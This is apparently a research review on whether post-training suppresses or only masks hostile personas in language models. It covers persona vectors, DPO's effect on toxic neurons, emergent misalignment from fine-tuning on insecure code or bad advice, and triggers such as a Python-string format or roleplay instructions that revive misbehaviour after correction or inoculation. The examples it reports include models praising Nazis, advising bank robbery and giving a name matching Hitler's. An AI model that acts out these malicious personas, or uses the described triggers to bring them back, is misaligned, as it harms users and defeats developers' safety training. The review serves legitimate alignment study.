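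P_after(reply | text) ∝ P_before(reply | text) × exp(r / β)

Here r is the reward for the reply, β sets the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The exponential is never zero, so any reply that was possible before training remains possible.

Suppose β is 0.1 and an insult scores one point less than a courteous reply. The odds of an insult then fall by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If 2.2 per cent of the base model's replies were hostile, about one in a million would be hostile after post-training. An assistant with ten million conversations a day would still insult about ten people.

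Actual training only approximates this ideal, and SFT usually has no such penalty, so it could change a model more drastically. The formula also doesn't distinguish suppression from masking. Developers calculate rewards only for the requests they train on, so the effect on a forum page depends on how well the change generalizes.

### Tracing rudeness through training

Researchers can look for a surviving hostile voice in the model's activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to base models and followed four traits through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released versions from many stages of training. The traits were evil, impolite, sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear) and humorous.

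To find the vector for a trait, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts, one that calls for the trait and one that calls for its opposite. Chen and colleagues had put these in the instructions to a chatbot. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character called Alex and had the model continue a sentence about him, such as what he would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. Another model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored well on both. They averaged the activations at one layer over the words of the remaining continuations and took the difference:

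v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation with its opposite)

To steer a model, they added this vector to its activations h at the same layer as it wrote:

h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Dividing by ‖v‖ gives the vector a length of 1. μ is the typical length of the model's activations at that layer, so c sets the size of the push as a fraction of that length. This made comparisons fairer between versions of the model whose activations differed in size.

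The impolite trait is unusually close to ridicule of people seeking help. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define it as rude, dismissive, condescending or brusque behaviour that makes the other person feel unwelcome or foolish. In one of their situations, somebody who clearly hasn't understood something basic asks Alex to explain it again. But in one description, the rude Alex skips pleasantries because he considers them dishonest, so the vector may capture bluntness as well as contempt.

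The researchers could extract working vectors after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The traits may have existed even earlier, because the method fails until a model can write coherently. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The evil and impolite vectors changed in parallel during training, which may mean that the model represents the two traits in related ways.

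The early vectors also steered the finished assistant, which had been through SFT, DPO and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They did so even though the earliest vectors pointed in a rather different direction from those at the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume".

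Their results for each stage partly support this. SFT weakened the effect of the impolite vector but strengthened the effects of the other three. The researchers suggest this is because the example dialogues in SFT are polite, which directly counters rudeness but not malice. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened during DPO, when the model first learned from comparisons that penalized harmful answers. The final stage made little further difference.

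The growth at SFT is harder to interpret. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute it to traits being easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but they extracted all the vectors for the comparison across stages from base versions. They also tested the base model on sentences about Alex and the later versions in chat format, so the format change might account for some of the difference. Comparing SFT with DPO avoids this problem because both versions used the chat format.

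A model can respond strongly to a steering vector even if it rarely shows the trait without steering. On neutral prompts, the final base model averaged only 1.6 out of 100 for evil without steering and about 14 with the standard vector.

A trait vector's effect and the model's actual behavior can move in opposite directions. DPO weakened the effect of the sycophancy vector in OLMo-3-7B, but Bhalla and colleagues report that training on Dolci, the open preference data released with OLMo 3, led to sycophantic answers and made models easier to jailbreak than they were after SFT. So the drop in the impolite vector's effect at SFT is weak evidence that the assistant became less likely to insult people.

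The same analysis on Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model, gave broadly similar results. Working vectors existed in the earliest available version, after 1.4 per cent of pretraining. Most still worked after post-training, which weakened them less than it did in OLMo. Evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens were an exception and had almost no effect on the finished assistant, but the early impolite vectors mostly kept working.

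These results are evidence that post-training does not remove the hostile voice, at least for rudeness. They also suggest that removing it would be difficult. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil trait from dialogues or stories instead of descriptions of Alex, they got vectors with cosine similarities below 0.5 to one another, yet each could make the model more malicious. Removing one direction would probably leave others that lead to similar behaviour.

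### What DPO changes inside a model

Persona vectors indicate that a trait is still available, but not how training keeps it out of the output. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gave an early answer by examining GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model, before and after DPO.

They looked at its feed-forward layers, which process each token's activations through thousands of units called neurons:

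output = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) × vᵢ

Each neuron i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The more closely the incoming activations x match the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to them. The function σ passes on strong matches and reduces weak ones to almost zero. Adding a value makes some words more likely to come next and others less likely.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then picked the 128 neurons whose values were most similar to the direction the classifier had found. Several of these neurons promoted contemptuous words. One promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promoted "whining", "idiots", "stupid" and "smug".

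The DPO training used Wikipedia sentences as prompts, each with an ordinary continuation as the preferred answer and a toxic one as the rejected answer. On 1,199 prompts chosen to draw extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But every set of parameters stayed nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original, and the toxic neurons' values had not changed. Small changes spread across earlier layers had shifted the activations so that they no longer matched the toxic neurons' keys. The neurons became active less often, but they could still promote insults.

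The model's predictions also changed less than its output suggests. Before DPO, it completed "You are such a piece of" with an obscenity. Afterwards, it wrote "work" and then praised the person's work, but the obscenity was still the third most likely next word and "trash" was the fourth. A program that samples from the most likely words could still pick either.

Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect of DPO by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The close match with the original score means little, because a tenfold change to toxic neurons might make almost any model more toxic. Still, scaling the keys would not have worked if DPO had destroyed what those neurons do.

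Later work supports the conclusion that DPO left the ability in place, but largely contradicts the explanation that toxicity fell because toxic neurons became less active. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied the same model, GPT-2, and three larger ones (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B). They took the pre-DPO version of each model and set its 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. If quieter toxic neurons were the main cause, this should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity, but it reproduced only 24 per cent in GPT-2 and between 2.5 and 16.5 per cent in the others.

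The rest came from small changes in the activity of neurons throughout the feed-forward layers. In each model, between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO and the others contributed more, for a modest net reduction. Some of the reduction came from neurons that counteract toxicity and became more active. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether each neuron's value pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative before DPO. Copying the changes in all four groups lowered toxicity further than DPO itself in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as far in the other two models.

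A developer therefore probably can't stop an assistant from ridiculing people by deleting a few neurons linked to rude language. But Yang and colleagues also found that the neurons' values barely changed in any of the models. This fits Coalson and colleagues' finding that toxic words still became likely in a model's intermediate layers after DPO. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small because DPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. If so, the penalty preserves the model's ability to insult people along with its general abilities.

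Both studies applied DPO to base models and tested them on plain sentences much like the training prompts. Neither checked whether the reduction carried over to a very different kind of text, so they provide little evidence about masking. They also provide little evidence about polite contempt, which toxicity classifiers often miss.

Yang and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi and others in which safety training mainly changed the first few words of a reply. If politeness training works the same way, the model may behave much like its base version after those first words. An accidental "stupid" at the start of a reply would then be unusually likely to lead to more insults, which would make Tencent's explanation of the Yuanbao case somewhat more plausible.

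### Refusal in base models

The studies of DPO and persona vectors both suggest that post-training mostly adjusts what a model already has. Refusal is a useful comparison because base models already do it, although people often assume that post-training creates it. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of three models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). They formatted each instruction as a dialogue turn and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the time and the chat models 90 per cent. Both kinds refused about 3 per cent of harmless requests.

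The researchers also calculated a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it to the base models' activations made them refuse over 88 per cent of the harmful requests. Removing it from the base versions of Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated their refusals, as it does in chat models. In these two, post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

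This may be a recent development. Qwen and Gemma came after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text could include its refusals. Commenters on the post added that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text from its pretraining data, and that the pretraining data for Qwen's next version included instructions with answers. LLaMA 1's web text predates ChatGPT. Its base version also refused about half the time, but in short, blunt statements, and it often seemed not to understand the request. Removing the refusal direction did not stop these refusals. Post-training may have changed LLaMA 1 more deeply, but the difference could also be because it was a less capable model.

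Another test described in the comments used Pythia 12B, also a base model from before ChatGPT's influence. It refused 13 per cent of the harmful requests. With a two-sentence introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand. The introduction changed the refusal rate more than post-training had changed the average for the other three models. The mixture formula predicts this if the base model can already play a character who refuses and the introduction gives that character more weight.

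By the same reasoning, a pretrained model can probably produce both courtesy and ridicule, and post-training mainly changes how often each appears. This is still an inference, because training that strengthens courtesy might also remove the capacity for ridicule.

Research on the concepts inside models supports the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues describe work on features, patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. A feature for sarcasm responds strongly to pretraining passages in which people are sarcastic, and adding it to an assistant's activations makes the assistant sarcastic too. They also report that the persona vector for evil breaks down into features for concepts such as psychological manipulation, conspiracy theories and insults. The post-trained assistant evidently still represents these concepts, and they can still affect its behaviour.

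Post-training creates some features that the base model lacks, but in one study by Minder and colleagues these made up less than 1 per cent of the total. They tend to involve tasks specific to assistants, such as refusing, responding to false information, answering questions about the model's emotions and handling the markers that divide a dialogue into turns. Even so few features could have a large effect on behaviour, since a single direction was enough to make base models refuse most harmful requests.

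The count may also be too low. Marks and colleagues point out that researchers may find features left over from pretraining easier to interpret than ones learned later. They also cite a study in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles appeared to gain new abilities, so post-training can sometimes do more than bring out existing ones.

### Whether pretraining or post-training has more influence

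Evan Hubinger's comment on *the void* supports the claim that post-training strongly suppresses the hostile voice, but not that it removes it. He argues that post-training exerts far more pressure than a small shift in the pretraining text can. That seems to imply that none of this matters much, but he was discussing which of two characters ends up "more accessible", and a character can become much less accessible and still be present.

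Others in the same discussion doubted that the pressure is enough to remove the hostile voice. The writer janus replied that post-training can transform the influence of earlier chatbots on a model, but that erasing it is much harder and not advisable. Instead, janus argued, it would be better to teach a model to acknowledge what Bing's Sydney did and to see itself as different. Vivek Hebbar worried that training may not revise probabilities in the orderly way such arguments assume, and suggested studying how "sticky" early biases are. *Alignment Pretraining* later provided some evidence that they can be, since the benefit of good examples in its pretraining text lasted through post-training.

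Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, come close to reversing Hubinger's argument. They argue that pretraining has the stronger hold because it involves so much more text. They treat a language model as a program for compressing data, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Training on several datasets is then like compressing them together with limited capacity, which goes mostly to the largest dataset. They derive a relationship for how the model changes when someone adds a small amount of new training data:

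|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

|D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and post-training datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the amounts by which the model's fit to each gets worse. Suppose pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and post-training used 1 billion. The new data would then damage what the model learned in post-training roughly 10,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further. They call the tendency to return to the pretraining distribution elasticity.

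In their experiments, further training on opposing examples quickly undid the effects of alignment, and the decline slowed once a model was close to its pretrained state. The tendency to revert was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) highlights another of their findings, that models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but got worse faster when trained on bad ones. The paper extends the idea to single training examples and proposes that a model reverts most readily when an example is far from what the aligned model would have predicted.

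If a small amount of training brings back the old behaviour, the model can't have lost it. Alignment differs in this way from filtering the pretraining data. When Rathi and Radford removed medical text before pretraining, the knowledge was slow to restore.

However, the theory is a poor guide to how strongly post-training can suppress a voice in the meantime. It assumes that a model learns from all its data together and that only the size of each dataset matters. In practice, post-training comes last, and developers can strongly influence a few behaviours with relatively little text. Hubinger's claim concerns how a model behaves when post-training ends, whereas Ji and colleagues mainly studied what happens if somebody then trains it further, so both could be right about the same model.

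A model that reverted completely to its pretraining distribution would rarely insult people, because most web text is civil. It would do so about as often as its base version, which in the worked example was in 2.2 per cent of first replies. If further training makes a model hostile much more often than this, it must do more than undo post-training.

### Text outside the assistant's turns

Masking and suppression predict the same behavior in ordinary conversations with an assistant, so researchers have to look at what a post-trained model writes outside them to tell the two apart. Marks and colleagues say that in their experience this text looks very similar to a base model's, as when Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request for a cat poem as notebook metadata.

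This is what one would expect if post-training mostly affects the assistant's turns, but it is weak evidence that a hostile voice survives outside them. Metadata is neutral, so a model could continue it exactly as its base version does and still have become less likely to write abuse.

The coin-toss experiment suggests that post-training has a wider effect, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences influenced words in the user's turn. But the text was still part of a dialogue with the usual labels, so it resembled the post-training examples much more than a forum page would. The same model also refused to continue the anthrax recipe, which had no dialogue format. That is better evidence of a wider effect, but developers probably train far harder against weapons instructions than against rudeness.

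Marks and colleagues give three possible reasons for such results, and these have different implications for ridicule:

- The Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, which would make people on a simulated forum more polite.
- The model may have learned to write situations that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. A forum quarrel might then stay as rude as before if the Assistant had no preference about how it ended.
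- The model itself, as distinct from any character, may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's. The effect on a forum page would then depend on whether those preferences include courtesy between strangers.

Kang and colleagues found that post-trained models were worse than their base versions at imitating the next human turn in Reddit threads, which is some evidence that post-training changes more than the assistant's replies. But the comparison measured how human the text seemed, and unconvincing posts can still be hostile.

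A direct test would compare the base and post-trained versions of one model. Researchers could give both the same civil requests, sometimes in chat format and sometimes as the opening post on a forum known for abuse, and have people count the replies that ridicule the asker. If the post-trained version were polite in chat but as hostile as the base version on the forum page, post-training would have only masked the hostile voice. If it were less hostile in both, post-training would have at least partly suppressed the voice. The forum page would need a few earlier insults, because without them a strongly suppressed voice might not appear and could be mistaken for one that had been removed.

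## What brings hostile characters back after post-training

If post-training leaves a hostile voice in place, further training could bring it back. Ji and colleagues found that examples of bad behaviour quickly undid a model's good behaviour. More surprisingly, Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer became malicious when people asked about completely different subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means malicious or harmful in general.

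### The original experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for Python code. Every answer in the training data contained insecure code, which the user had not asked for and was not warned about. A follow-up paper, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

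The original study included two controls. One model learned to answer the same requests with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because it changed only the requests. Its result fits Marks and colleagues' rule for what a training example teaches.

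A judge model scored each answer for alignment and coherence, so that garbled text did not count as malice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide, though those 48 questions were also likely to draw out bad behaviour.

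Many of the test questions resemble sincere requests for help. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 of them, including messages from someone whose boyfriend left her over a late period and from a babysitter whose nephew's throat feels strange after eating. But the judges look for harmful or malicious answers, so they might pass a reply that mocked the babysitter while giving sound advice.

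These rates also pose a problem for the idea that fine-tuning simply revises the odds of different characters. Suppose a malicious character were only 1 per cent more likely than a well-meaning one to write each insecure answer. After the roughly 6,000 such answers in the training set, the odds of malice would have grown by a factor of 1.01⁶⁰⁰⁰, a number with 26 digits. The model should have been malicious nearly all the time, yet most of its answers were harmless. Either training changes a model much less than this calculation implies, or the character that best fits the examples misbehaves only occasionally.

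### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers in any area made the model misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, GPT-4o told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

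To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations h from a few features at a time, out of a very long list:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the fᵢ at zero for any given token, which makes each feature more likely to match one recognisable concept. Researchers can guess what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is most active.

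Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder, which had 2.1 million features, on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions, before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, and selected the ten that most strongly affected misbehaviour.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the activations of ordinary GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their misbehaviour. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

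Several of the other nine features were closer to ridicule. One was most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, another on sarcasm in reported speech, and a third on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. A fourth was active on scathing reviews and associated with words such as "pathetic" and "dreadful". The sarcasm features were particularly active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, perhaps because people who give absurd advice are often joking.

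This is the most direct evidence available that a hostile voice in an assistant reuses one the model learned in pretraining. It does not show that reuse is the whole explanation, because an autoencoder trained only on pretraining text is poorly suited to finding a feature that fine-tuning created.

The model trained on insecure code needed very little training on correct code to behave well again. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the original fault, reduced the figure to 0.5 per cent. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

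### The web text behind the features

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this work on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time. The training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for empathetic language, responses to a crisis and the assistant's identity. The researchers did not test for ridicule, but more sarcasm and less empathy are roughly what one would expect in an assistant that had begun to ridicule people.

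The researchers then searched a million web documents from Dolma 3 for text that activated the harmful features. The villain features responded to descriptions of dark fictional characters and stories of domination. The sarcasm features responded to documents on many subjects with a tone of irony, mockery or cynical criticism. Most of the top documents were blogs, opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters. This is slight evidence that hostile voices come from characters and writing styles rather than mainly from forum threads. The search is only a rough guide, because nobody outside the companies knows whether these models were trained on the same documents.

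Vetter and colleagues also tested whether such documents could make an assistant misaligned. They paired each document with a suitable request and trained models to give the document as the answer, after removing web clutter but keeping its content and tone. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, in a model that was incoherent 32 per cent of the time. When they trained models on new requests and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4 per cent, with little incoherence. Training the same model on pairs inspired by random documents produced a rate of only 4 per cent.

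Both the content and the form of the documents therefore mattered. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning ties a character from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that examples written like an assistant's answers do this efficiently. If so, raw mocking threads late in training might do less harm than the same scorn written as dialogues with an assistant. Wang and colleagues likewise found that ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

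Nadaf tested more directly whether the relevant structure exists before the harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions during training on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model raised its rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

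The structure was evidently there beforehand, but Nadaf extracted it from a post-trained model, so it may not have come from pretraining. Blocking it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character as well as its tendency to become one.

### What recent base models know about assistants

In recent models, fine-tuning on bad answers probably doesn't just erase a thin layer of politeness added by post-training, because the models can also learn politeness from the many chatbot conversations in their pretraining text. In an informal trial, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was given the question "How do I make a quick buck?" in a chat format and suggested freelance work, online surveys and selling unwanted belongings. When a snippet of code indicated that Claude was answering, the model said that as an AI language model it had no personal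 wishes. These replies were hand-picked, but most of the others were similar.

The model had therefore already learned both what a helpful assistant is like and that assistants do not normally sabotage people's code. Fine-tuning on sabotage could then teach it that this is not an assistant under normal conditions. The smallest change that would account for the examples may be a switch to the "evil chatbot" that people coax out of assistants and post online. In one of about 30 replies in the trial, the assistant behaved like this character and wished for a way to kill the president. If this explanation is right, a base model already contains a hostile version of the assistant as well as a helpful one, and wider knowledge of good assistants won't necessarily protect against it.

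### Damage to the ability to keep characters apart

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning, besides making a model malicious, damages its ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct. They call this persona-model collapse. A model that becomes malicious may therefore not have switched cleanly from one character to another.

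Costa and Vicente asked four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5) to answer a questionnaire in character. They compared three versions of each model: the original, one trained on secure code and one trained on insecure code. Each model played 100 people, one of them a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 items about morality from 0 to 5. One item was whether all children need to learn respect for authority. It answered each item ten times in each role.

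They calculated two main quantities. Susceptibility, S, measures how much the average ratings differ between characters. Robustness, R, measures how consistently a model answers as the same character:

R = 1 / σ̄

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the ten repeated ratings, averaged over all characters and items. A model that played its characters well would give each one stable and fairly nuanced opinions.

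After training on insecure code, S rose by 70 per cent on average and R fell by 75 per cent. The models had become more extreme and less consistent. The results for GPT-4o show both changes:

| Version of GPT-4o | Ratings of 0 or 5 | Cases, out of 3,000, in which repeated ratings differed by at least 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 0 |
| Trained on secure code | 48% | 2 |
| Trained on insecure code | 73% | 109 |

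A general loss of ability does not seem to explain this. None of the four models did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge, and all three versions of GPT-4o looked up numbers in a table without mistakes. GPT-4o also showed the same pattern on a personality questionnaire.

Costa and Vicente then examined Qwen3's activations as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the differences between characters are spread over:

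PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. If all the variation lay along one direction, PR would be 1, and if it were spread equally over ten, PR would be 10. At the model's last layer, insecure code had lowered PR by 10.5 per cent, about 7 percentage points more than secure code had. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two versions differed by only half a percentage point.

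Fine-tuning in general caused much of the damage. Training on secure code also lowered R, by 60 per cent, and left Qwen3 less coherent on open questions than training on insecure code did. The evidence that harmful training has an additional effect is clearest in GPT-4o, which remained coherent.

Costa and Vicente accept that collapse can happen alongside a shift towards a darker character, but a simple shift does not explain one of their results. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low, but most of the models trained on insecure code rated almost everything high. A collapsed model should also be erratic. Yuanbao's short, fluent insults look more like those of a consistently hostile character, though a few lines of text are not much to judge by.

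In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) give another reason to doubt that the model adopts one coherent villain persona. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. The latter could still have adopted a villain persona, since many fictional villains claim to be good, but allowing for this makes the persona theory harder to refute.

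### Closeness to the training examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation more firmly. They used the model's activations from before the harmful training to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the harmful training data. Prompts closer to that data tended to get more malicious answers after training. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format of the training data, from advice to code or the reverse, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

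Researchers also instructed models to act evil, without any harmful training. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and malice was only −0.08. They conclude from this that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, so an instructed persona does not behave in any one typical way. A persona could also depend on context, appearing mainly when a request resembles the training examples.

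The study is good evidence that the misbehaviour follows a predictable pattern, but weaker evidence of its cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the cause is still contested, and that the competing explanations come from experiments too different to test them against one another.

### Which bad examples matter most

Some examples of bad advice do much more harm than others. Paulo and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers were misaligned. They then used influence functions to estimate how much each example had contributed to the misalignment, removed some, and trained the model again.

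Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. In another test, the researchers kept only 5 per cent of the data, and the rate was as high as 60 per cent or as low as 20 per cent, depending on which examples they kept.

It is hard to say what makes an example influential. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but choosing examples by these qualities, or with a classifier for harmful text, worked less well than choosing them by their influence scores. The influential examples differed from model to model, and for career and educational advice the scores from two models were sometimes negatively correlated. A company therefore can't rely on reading its own data carefully, or on a list of dangerous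 examples made for another company's model.

### Good answers in the wrong setting

Training examples can cause harm even if every answer in them is appropriate. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 harmless examples at a time. In one set, the answers recommended choosing animals by sex for breeding, which is normal in farming. After training on this set, the models often recommended choosing people by sex in situations such as hiring. The researchers call this context confusion and found it in two other areas.

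| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping or sharing research data | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Descriptions of dangerous feats and combat | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Unlike emergent misalignment, the fault mostly stayed within the matching subject, so a general safety test would probably miss it. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help the model trained on research data, but adding examples from the affected subject did. Bakman and colleagues attribute the effect to similar internal representations: training changed how the model processed requests about research data, and its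 processing of requests about private data changed in the same way.

Even if training a model to mock poems on request doesn't change its character, as the rule of Marks and colleagues implies, context confusion could spread the mockery to sincere requests with similar wording, such as "What do you think of my poem?" If so, the insults would be limited to a few subjects, and general training in politeness might not stop them. Nobody has tested this, and the original request for mockery is a strong cue that might keep the mockery from spreading.

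### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes need to train on useful examples that also show an unwanted trait. In inoculation prompting, they begin each training example with an instruction that asks for the trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues explain that insecure code, for example, is no longer evidence of malice if somebody asked for it.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this on a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" came before every training example, the model later answered in English, but often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used all capitals.

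Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code, and before examples from two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The resulting models were far less misaligned on ordinary questions but still wrote insecure code. An instruction of a similar form that did not mention the fault did not help. They suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model's behavior in general.

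A developer could use the same method when training a model on forum answers that are expert but scornful. If an instruction such as "You ridicule people who ask for help" came before each answer, the model might learn the expertise without the scorn. The Spanish experiment makes this plausible, since it also separated the manner of an answer from its other qualities.

A trait suppressed by inoculation can still come back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on personal answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. When they asked such a model its name in the format of the training examples, it gave Hitler's 31 per cent of the time. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these gave Hitler's name at most 1 per cent of the time when asked without the instruction, but almost every time when asked with it. Even the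 instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the name back. An assistant inoculated against ridicule might therefore become ruder when a company instructs it never to ridicule anyone.

Other harmless instructions had similar effects on models inoculated while learning insecure code. An instruction that closely matched two of the lines xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025 produced particularly high rates of misalignment. The same instruction did not make ordinary GPT-4.1 misaligned, which suggests it may do serious harm only in a model already disposed to misbehave. However, the test used isolated questions, while Grok was replying to threads that were sometimes already hateful.

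*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that instructions bring back more of the unwanted behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the original instruction produced. Developers may therefore be able to predict some of the wordings that will bring it back.

### Misbehaviour that corrective training leaves behind

Corrective training has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers, after which it behaved well on the standard questions. But when told to answer in the form of a Python string, as in the original training, it gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as without the instruction.

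The difference was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the ordinary questions were misaligned, but adding the Python instruction raised this to 22.3 per cent. The good examples had masked the misbehaviour by confining it to requests that resembled the bad examples. The quick recovery Wang and colleagues reported may therefore have been less complete than it looked.

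One of the original controls now looks less reassuring too. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code requested for teaching purposes behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing material for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

### How much of this applies to ordinary use

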